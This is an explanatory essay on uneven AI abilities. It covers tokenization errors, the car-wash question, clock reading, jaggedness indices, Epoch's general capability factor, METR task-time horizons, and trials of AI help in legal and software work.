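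Mineault and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, to build a web page for practising chess, with three positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of sound code for a board with draggable pieces, but the chess positions were often invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The page had already loaded a chess library that could have caught this error. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would have tried the puzzles. The researchers also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeated feedback, but it kept using the same failing approach. These models are about a year old, and the researchers expected that newer ones might get this task right.

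Mineault and colleagues also look at how fast success drops as tasks get longer. If a model made fatal errors at a constant rate, one that completed 80% of one-hour tasks would complete half of three-hour tasks. Leading models since GPT-4 have done better. One that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes about half of five-hour ones, while a person with the same success rate on one-hour tasks completes about half of 25-hour ones. The researchers attribute the difference to people's ability to notice and repair their mistakes. The pattern for models hardly changed between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, even though the length of task they complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours.

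The human figure is weak evidence for their explanation because it pools many people. A mix of strong and weak workers would produce a similar pattern even if none ever corrected a mistake, since the strong ones would keep succeeding at long tasks.

They have better evidence that developers pay little attention to these abilities. They sorted the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by the least developed ability each one tests. Hardly any test abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, in which the model must work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which it helps customers. But the categories are rather coarse. For example, visual perception counts as an ability that AI has mastered, even though the models have trouble with clocks.

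None of this shows that missing data causes the failures. Abilities that are hard to record may also be hard to learn for some other reason. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with additional records of how people think, and compare the copies on tasks like the chess page. Mineault and colleagues propose starting with about 500 hours of data, which could include eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud.

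If Mineault and colleagues are right, more ordinary text will help only slowly, but new kinds of data could close the gaps without a new way of learning. They agree about the cause with people who expect the gaps to last under current methods, but they are more optimistic about closing them. There may also be an easier fix than recording brain activity. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers gets rewarded when catching a mistake leads it to the right answer, so it can learn to check its work even if few people wrote down how they do it. Mineault's team also credits training after pre-training with recovering some of the missing abilities.

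### Text in pieces and pictures in patches

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number, so a language model receives numbers rather than letters. To make the list of possible tokens, developers typically start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry".

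In 2024, chatbots that could write essays and programs often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The model had received the word as three numbers, one for each piece, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece has two r's. To count them, the model must have learned the spelling of each piece from the fairly rare places where people spell words out. Someone who had learned English only by ear would have similar trouble.

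Tokenization may also have contributed to models' mistake of judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. A tokenizer can turn the digits after the point into a single token, so the model may compare 11 with 9. The training data may have contributed too, because software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

Larger models can memorise more spellings, but changing the procedure solved the problem more thoroughly. If the model first writes the word with spaces between the letters, each letter becomes its own token and is easy to count. The model can also run a line of code to count them. Leading models now reason before they answer and can use either method without being told, so the strawberry question is of historical interest. It illustrated Gans's view that the harm comes from not knowing where the gaps are, since anyone who knew about tokens could have predicted a failure that made no sense to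 other users.

Pictures go through a similar step. In a common design, software cuts the picture into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers for the language model. Developers often train the encoder to match pictures to their captions. A caption might describe "a clock on a station wall" but will rarely give the time, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve the exact angle of the hands. Advertisements also nearly always show watches set to about ten past ten, so they provide few examples of other times.

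If the details are lost before reasoning begins, that would explain why extra reasoning hardly helped the models of 2025 read clocks. Scores have risen since then, and either better encoders or more pictures of clocks could have raised them, but we can't tell which from the scores. Problems with input format are the best evidence in this section that gaps will close, because developers can find out exactly what the model receives and change it, although they may have to do so again for each new kind of input.

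### When an obvious detail overrides the goal

The car-wash question from February 2026 doesn't depend on tokens or specialist knowledge. Models know that a car has to be at the car wash, but most of them still recommended walking. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Opper asked each model the question ten times. Five models were right every time, and 33 never were. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite got ten out of ten, while the newer and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro got four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that someone might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

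The question is less trivial for people than it sounds. When a polling company asked 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others may have answered too quickly, as the models arguably did.

A likely cause is that models have learned from a great deal of text that people walk short distances, so "50 metres" influences their answer more than the purpose of the trip does. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a 2026 paper, calls this salience bias.

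In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in seven open models, where they could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question. The researchers then replaced either the distance or the goal with a contradictory phrase, and changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. With neutral phrases, the ratio was 1.2 to 19. The distance generally mattered more, but the ratio depends so heavily on the replacement text that Li and colleagues don't base their conclusions on its size.

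Their better evidence comes from varying the distance between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Someone who wants coffee should walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For someone who wants to wash a car, the distance shouldn't matter. But in every model the two curves had nearly the same shape:

preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − a roughly constant amount

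The goal therefore counted as one more factor weighed against the distance, when it should have determined the answer. The six models that got the question wrong started recommending driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but for the same kind of reason. It was less likely to recommend walking in general. For coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking a probability of only about 70%, so a modest effect from the goal was enough to switch its answer to driving. In Opper's test, which used a different format, this model was right in one of ten runs.

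A model can therefore get the question right without taking the car into account. To find out which models do, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the hidden obstacle, because a lamp is easy to carry. They score each model by its selectivity:

selectivity = how often it allows for the obstacle when there is one − how often it does so when there isn't

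A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always assumes an obstacle scores 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, GPT-5.4 0.61 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, which is probably slightly too high because the researchers kept only questions on which these people largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real obstacle, but it assumed one that wasn't there 18% of the time.

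These tests used the models as they were in July 2026. By then most models handled hidden obstacles well, except when something has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. They got 73% of those questions right, and at least 92% of every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. Neither test includes the top models of late 2026. Those models may well get the original question right, but that would prove little, because the question has been widely shared online since February.

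Better instructions help with the original question, though not very reliably. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 85% correct when it was told to set out the situation and the task before answering. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the same instructions, but between 0% and 30% when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products. Li and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity. Some of the apparent improvements in other tests may just be models becoming more cautious about everything.

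In Apple's altered maths problems, such as the one with five small kiwis, models used a detail they should have ignored. In the car wash question, they make the opposite mistake and overlook the unstated fact that the car has to be there. In both cases the model may be following a pattern that usually works. School problems rarely contain a number that the pupil shouldn't use, and advice about 50-metre trips rarely concerns someone who needs to bring a car.

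Scale alone does not look like a reliable fix, since the preference for walking did not fall steadily with size among the models Li and colleagues tested. Training on this one question would teach a model about car washes but perhaps not about tyres. That pattern fits Sutskever's claim that models generalise worse than people. But DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched the human raters, so the problem does not seem inherent to language models. Training on pairs of questions might be more promising, because a model couldn't do well on both questions by always being cautious.

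### Steps that a model learns only in part

Many tasks contain a smaller task that nobody grades separately. Someone who recommends which product to drop must first add up the sales of each, and a wrong total can spoil otherwise good advice. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, designed a game to test how well a network learns such a step from feedback on the final result alone.

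Each board in the game has four records, and each record adds an amount to one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to total the slots. The upper layer is to predict whether the next board will be low, medium or high, which depends only on the totals in slot 1. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a medium one leaves it unchanged. The probabilities of low, medium and high are 50%, 25% and 25% when the switch is off, and 25%, 25% and 50% when it is on. To predict well, the network has to judge the slot 1 total correctly and remember whether the switch is on.

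Tsiokos trained very small networks, with about 40,000 weights each, on the predictions alone. Their average error was tiny, but on some sequences he constructed to test them, they were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the opposite position.

He then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Before the networks were trained, a probe could read the slot 1 total on 26% to 37% of boards. After training, it could do so on 97% to 98%. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the figure fell from about 30% to between 5% and 10%. When Tsiokos changed the game so that all five totals mattered, probes could read all five. The networks had apparently learned the part of the addition that the task required and little else.

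Performance was uneven even within slot 1. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 boards they misjudged had a slot 1 total next to one of the cutoffs between low, medium and high. Such boards make up less than 4% of all boards, so a test on a random sample would mostly miss the problem.

Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time. Some networks had also learned to report the totals, and got all five right on roughly 80% of boards, but they misjudged more boards than networks trained on the prediction alone. When he connected the reported totals to the part of the network that makes the prediction, the number of misjudged boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17, which shows that the networks had been computing useful totals without making good use of them.

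The format of the totals also mattered. Given perfect totals, three networks misjudged 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible value had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the totals were fractions.

Further training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly on 1,555 test cases and gave them a single training update aimed only at the prediction. Afterwards they got 393, 5 and 518 of them right. When he blocked that update from reaching the part that did the adding, their addition stayed perfect. If something similar happens in large models, it could help explain why a new version sometimes fails at a task the old one could do.

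The half-learned addition accounts for about half of the failures he examined. Of 162 sequences he selected for diagnosis, 42 had errors above his limit. In 20 of them the network got the current board wrong, and in 3 it carried information incorrectly from one board to the next. The other 19 remain unexplained. Some networks failed his tests even when their totals were perfect.

In Gans's model, an AI is unreliable where it has too few known points. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation here, because networks trained on the same data made very different numbers of mistakes depending on how their parts were connected. Training on extra boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix the errors. Changing the networks' design reduced errors more. If that result carried over to large models, it would support the view that gaps last until developers find new methods.

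This result may not carry over to larger models. GPT-3 already had about four million times as many weights as these networks, and Tsiokos leaves the question open. Current models also have something like the connection he added, because when a model writes out its working, each intermediate total becomes part of the text it uses for the next step. That may be one reason working step by step improved models' maths so much.

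## Whether one general ability lies underneath, and whether the gaps are narrowing

Anyone who claims that AI is becoming less jagged needs a way to measure jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that nobody was measuring it yet, and proposed an index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They work at Google DeepMind, but the proposal is not company policy.

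### An index of jaggedness

The calculation starts with a z-score for each task, which is how far the model is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z of 2 beats about 98% of them. Morris and colleagues then clip z at a limit such as 3, counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. Without this limit, one skill at which computers are far ahead of people, like long multiplication, would outweigh all the others.

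The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across tasks:

J = square root of the average of (z − average z)²

J is 0 whenever the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task, so a model with a J of 0 can still be useless.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question contest for strong American school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

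| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so by this measure Gemini became about 40% less jagged in one generation.

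Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model, but the example shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro got an average of 1.8 of the 15 maths questions wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.75 wrong. On the puzzles, the error rate fell from 59% to 25%. Errors fell by about 58% on both tasks, which suggests that the two skills improved at the same rate, whereas the index shows visual reasoning catching up fast.

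The difference arises because the tests have a maximum score. A perfect score gives a z of only 2.50 on the maths contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that never made a mistake on either test would still have a J of 0.47.

J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The maths average comes from students good enough to enter the contest. If ordinary adults got half a question right on average, with a standard deviation of one question, both models' z-scores in maths would be above 12. The index would clip these to 3, and J would rise from 1.5 to about 2.0 for one model and from 0.9 to about 1.3 for the other.

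The mix of tests also affects J. If a model is two standard deviations above people at maths and one below at vision, J is 1.5 with five tests of each, but 0.9 with nine maths tests and one vision test.

Clipping causes the most trouble, because it hides differences at both ends of the scale. Nearly all adults can read a clock, so their scores are probably close together. If they averaged 90% with a standard deviation of five points, every score below 75% would count as −3, and the rise in the best ClockBench score from 13.3% to 66.7% would not have changed the index. At the top end, a model that was 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above on another would get 3 for both, and a J of 0. As AI passes the limit on more tasks, J must fall towards zero, however uneven the AI's abilities are.

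An employer may not mind unevenness far above the human level, but a falling J would not show that AI was becoming more even. Morris and colleagues mention another version, based on medians, that would handle extreme scores without a fixed limit. They also recommend publishing the whole profile of z-scores. J is a single number, so it can't show which skills are weak or whether one of the strong ones is dangerous.

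### The human yardstick

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are uneven too. They recognise faces very well and multiply badly, but the index treats the human pattern as flat and measures everything else against it. Someone could object that AI just has different strengths and weaknesses from ours, as a dolphin does, and isn't uneven.

This is right as a point about the definition, and it undermines the idea that a jagged system must be immature. It also gives a reason to doubt that jaggedness will disappear by itself. Evolution and schooling produced the human profile of abilities, and there is no obvious reason why training on text and checkable problems should produce the same one unless developers aim for it.

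The unevenness still matters, because employers designed jobs for people, and each job bundles tasks that one person can usually do. Exams and supervision also rely on the human pattern of abilities. Coey points out that people are jagged relative to each other too, and that the worrying possibility is an alien kind of jaggedness that institutions aren't built to handle. Comparing an AI with people is the right way to decide what work to give it, but a poor way to judge its intelligence.

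### One scale for 41 benchmarks

Researchers can also compare models with one another, which requires no human scores. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that education researchers developed for comparing students who had sat different exams. According to Epoch AI, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

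expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the published scores, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The same improvement in a model can therefore produce a sudden jump on one benchmark and a slow climb on another, which is a reason to be careful with any single trend, including the one for clocks.

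Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which makes it more reasonable to summarise each model with one number. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

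Principal component analysis is a more direct way to look for a general factor. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second that explains as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general performance across the benchmarks.

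Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got a much higher figure, 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks. The benchmarks were all made up of short written problems with a right answer, covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, science and short programs. Epoch's data also included watching videos, operating a computer and running a simulated factory. The general factor probably looks smaller in Epoch's data mainly because the tests are more varied, and it might look smaller still if they included work with no right answer.

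For comparison, Krakauer says that the first component of people's scores on mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Karpathy contrasted AI with people, whose abilities he called "all highly correlated", but by these statistics the abilities of AI models are at least as correlated as people's.

### What is left over

The second component in Epoch's data was much smaller, and borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively bad at video and very hard maths. The researcher who found it couldn't work out what it measured until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, so the component may reflect the company's priorities.

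Progress over time is another possible explanation for the first component, besides general ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are strongly correlated because both grow with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Epoch warns that, for this reason, benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations.

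Comparing models of about the same age avoids this problem. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models from late 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length had begun to specialise, becoming better at searching for an answer than at recalling one.

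The 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that four cannot confirm that the general factor is breaking up, which would be an important finding. If you gave four models random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because there are so few numbers to fit.

Epoch's post describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to raise them together. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. But on tasks that no developer has targeted, AI would still improve in the deep world and would hardly improve in the contingent one.

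According to the post, the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The training experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest something in between, because training on maths greatly improved programming but helped conversation much less.

### Why correlated scores leave room for large gaps

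Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a maths test, and 10%, 30% and 50% on reading clocks. People score 30% and 90%. The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet the best model is 50 points ahead of people at maths and 40 points behind them on clocks.

A general factor is compatible with jaggedness because the factor describes how models rank against each other, while jaggedness describes how their level in each skill compares with people's. Epoch's formula gives the clock task in this example a high difficulty, so the scores fit well and the gap no longer shows. The gap would reappear if Epoch added a person to the data. The person's clock score would imply a very high capability and their maths score a low one, and no single number could fit both.

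Even if there were only one ability, the gaps would close at different times. If people score 80% on both of Epoch's example benchmarks, then by Epoch's formula a model matches them on ARC-AGI at a capability of about 152 and on WeirdML at about 163. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out roughly a year later, so at that pace the second gap would close about half a year after the first. With a harder benchmark or a flatter slope, the delay could be several years.

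A general factor can also hide a weakness that none of the benchmarks tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with people across a range of abilities. As Krakauer describes it, the paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and bases the comparison on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human thinking into broad abilities. AI's weakest ability in this comparison was memory. The five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis would not reveal this, because every question is self-contained and a model can answer it without remembering anything from last week.

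The profile is better than a single index for deciding what to use AI for, but it has problems too. Morris and colleagues warn that a list of human abilities may leave out skills that only machines have. They add that researchers still need to check whether an AI that scores well on a cognitive test will also do well at practical work. Profiles also go out of date. Mollick named memory as the main gap in December 2025, but eleven months later his complaints about Claude Fable 5.2 were mostly about taste.

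### Gaps that have narrowed

The gap in clock reading has clearly narrowed. The 2026 AI Index reported the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad alongside a best clock-reading score of 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. That 40-point gap was down from 76 points in September 2025. By September 2026 the best model scored 66.7% and people 90.7%, a gap of 24 points. On the visual puzzles, Gemini went from well below the human average to above it in one generation.

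Coey nevertheless argued in May 2026 that the distance between AI's best and worst performance was growing, because the best kept rising while the worst stayed far below the human level. This is probably true if "worst" means the worst task anyone can find at a given moment. But that task changes. Clock reading used to be a leading candidate, and when AI gets better at it, people point to something else. Epoch's post also mentions this selection effect, in which benchmarks attract attention because the top models do badly on them. A fair test of whether the gap is growing would have to follow a fixed list of tasks over time.

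Coey also thinks that judging AI by its worst performance is riskier than it sounds. If AI is very jagged, its average ability will be far beyond people's by the time its weakest skill matches theirs, so anyone who waits until then to take AI seriously will be late.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress ranks tasks by length instead of subject. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, had skilled people attempt more than a hundred software tasks and recorded how long they took. It then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the chance of success at each length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works.

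GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, the agent would succeed on all six runs for only one task in 64. So GPT-5 was reliably good at some software tasks and reliably bad at others of similar length.

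Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best public model could manage tasks of about an hour. Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, measured on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

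Horizons are much shorter for some other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one kind of work has a horizon a hundredth as long as software's, about 16 minutes instead of 27 hours, and both double every 3.6 months. The shorter horizon will reach 27 hours in about two years. By then software's horizon will still be a hundred times longer, at 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

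In that example, each gap closes two years late, but the AI's abilities never become more even. The first two views would both be partly right. Which is more useful depends on whether someone is planning for the next two years or the next ten.

METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what AI can do inside companies, and that the gap is growing. His best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones in October, compared with 23% and 13% in March. A rough curve through these figures suggests that in October the agents completed half of the tasks that take a little over two hours, and in March half of those that take a little under one hour.

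That is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the difference arises because METR's testers know nothing about a project when they start, so a task that takes them a day might take an experienced employee an hour or two. The rest probably reflects messier work, which is what matters to an employer. But OpenAI's figures also imply a doubling about every five months, so they are better evidence of a lower level of ability than of slow progress.

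### Why measurement is getting harder

As models improve, test tasks have to get longer, and long tasks are expensive. If METR paid three people to attempt each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours, it would need about 8,100 hours of skilled work, or four years for one person. In practice, it has fewer long tasks and often has to estimate how long they take.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where she now works, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had succeeded at so many of the tasks that few were left to show its limits. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was labelling estimates above 16 hours as unreliable on its existing tasks.

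New tasks solve that problem but make results harder to compare with earlier ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its task set. A model with twice the horizon of another on the old version had about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one, so the same models show somewhat faster progress on the new version. With only seven models, the true factor could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 2.6.

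Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit of the evidence on AI progress came from METR's tasks, so any flaw in those tasks would affect all 52. He doesn't blame METR, since the remedy is for other groups to run comparable long-term measurements.

Another problem is that a good automatic test is also good training material. METR (2026) pointed out in January that anything a computer can grade can be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating how well models do in the real world, an evaluator would have to build more realistic practice tasks than the AI companies do. Automatic tests therefore overstate models' ability most on the work where the second view expects models to be strongest, and they can't measure the work where it expects models to be weak.

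### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's November update therefore added open-ended tasks that people had to judge. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

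These results support the second view, since they come from the same models that match skilled people at coding, but they don't show that the gap is permanent. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. The evaluation task can't show by how much, because a model that goes from hopeless to nearly good enough still scores zero. METR's staff also design evaluations professionally, and most people's proposals would probably fall short of their standards too. The philosophical grading is a better measure of progress, because it grades people and models on the same scale.

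The gaps that developers can measure automatically have mostly narrowed, often within a year or two. Models are also getting better at work that needs judgment, but they still do it worse than people, and nobody knows whether that gap is closing as fast.

### What would separate the first two views

The gaps could close or last in either of Epoch's worlds, deep or contingent. They can close in a contingent world if developers keep paying to close them, which is roughly how Amodei describes the process, and they can last for years in a deep world if some work is far harder for AI than the rest. Which world we are in would matter if investment slowed, because in a contingent world every percentage point "must be paid for", as Epoch's post puts it, and weak areas would stop improving once the money ran out.

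Epoch's post suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by choosing the tasks before testing any model on them. They might draw twenty at random from ordinary jobs, including some that only an expert can judge, and keep them secret. Experts would then grade answers from people and from each new model without knowing which were which. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would keep differences in release date from being mistaken for a general factor.

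If models caught up with people on nearly all twenty tasks within two or three years, including the ones no developer had worked on, the first view would be right about the gaps, and Epoch's deep world would look much more likely. If they caught up only on the tasks a computer can mark, and people's lead on the others stayed about the same through several generations of models, that would be the best evidence yet for the second view.

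## Whether AI help raises some work and lowers other work in later trials

Most later trials of professional work found that AI helped, and few found the kind of loss that the BCG consultants suffered on the brand case. This is partly because Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, and hardly anyone has done so since. A trial that uses only tasks AI is good at can't detect losses, so the shortage of reported losses doesn't show that they are rare at work. The gains look larger with the agents of 2026, but when researchers again chose a task on which the AI makes a convincing mistake, most people who finished it handed in that mistake.

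### Legal work with three generations of models

Researchers have run at least three randomised trials of AI help with law students, each using a newer model than the last. The tasks differed, so comparing the trials gives only a rough idea of how the effect of AI help changes as models improve.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, tested GPT-4, the model the consultants had used. Sixty law students did four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most.

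In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students did six tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and it was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. Vincent is a legal tool that retrieves relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work, which GPT-4 had not done. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

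AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also introduced new hallucinations into their work. With Vincent, the hallucination rate was about the same as without AI. A memo written with o1-preview could therefore be better argued but less reliable, much like the consultants' notes on the brand case. An invented source is easier to catch than a bad recommendation, though, because a colleague can look it up.

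Four University of Minnesota professors published the third trial in April 2026. About 100 students worked on an unfamiliar topic, legal restrictions that stay with personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the stages. First, students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo on the rule contained in five legal sources, with one group using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other working unaided. Next, without AI, all the students answered six questions from memory and spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's case, using their own memos. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise that analysis with Gemini.

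AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students who had used AI also wrote better analyses of the client's case later, when nobody had it. They may have understood the law better or just had a better memo to work from.

The losses came in the revision, where weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. This suggests that the frontier depends on the writer, since the same tool on the same task could help people whose work is worse than the AI's and harm people whose work is better. The evidence is weak, however, because everyone revised with AI, leaving no comparison group that revised without it. Regression to the mean would also, on its own, lower the grades of some strong drafts.

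### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

The best-known loss from AI help since the consultants' experiment was in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

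Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. Because the list was set in advance, a developer with AI couldn't look more productive by splitting one job into three. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

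METR measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and the result was +19%. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, to about 80 minutes. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

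The raw difference was larger, at 34%. The jobs in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for replies (4% of their time), and review and clean up the AI's output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on jobs they knew well. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, which is one of Toner's reasons for expecting gaps to last. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, but 246 tasks are too few to settle how much each contributed.

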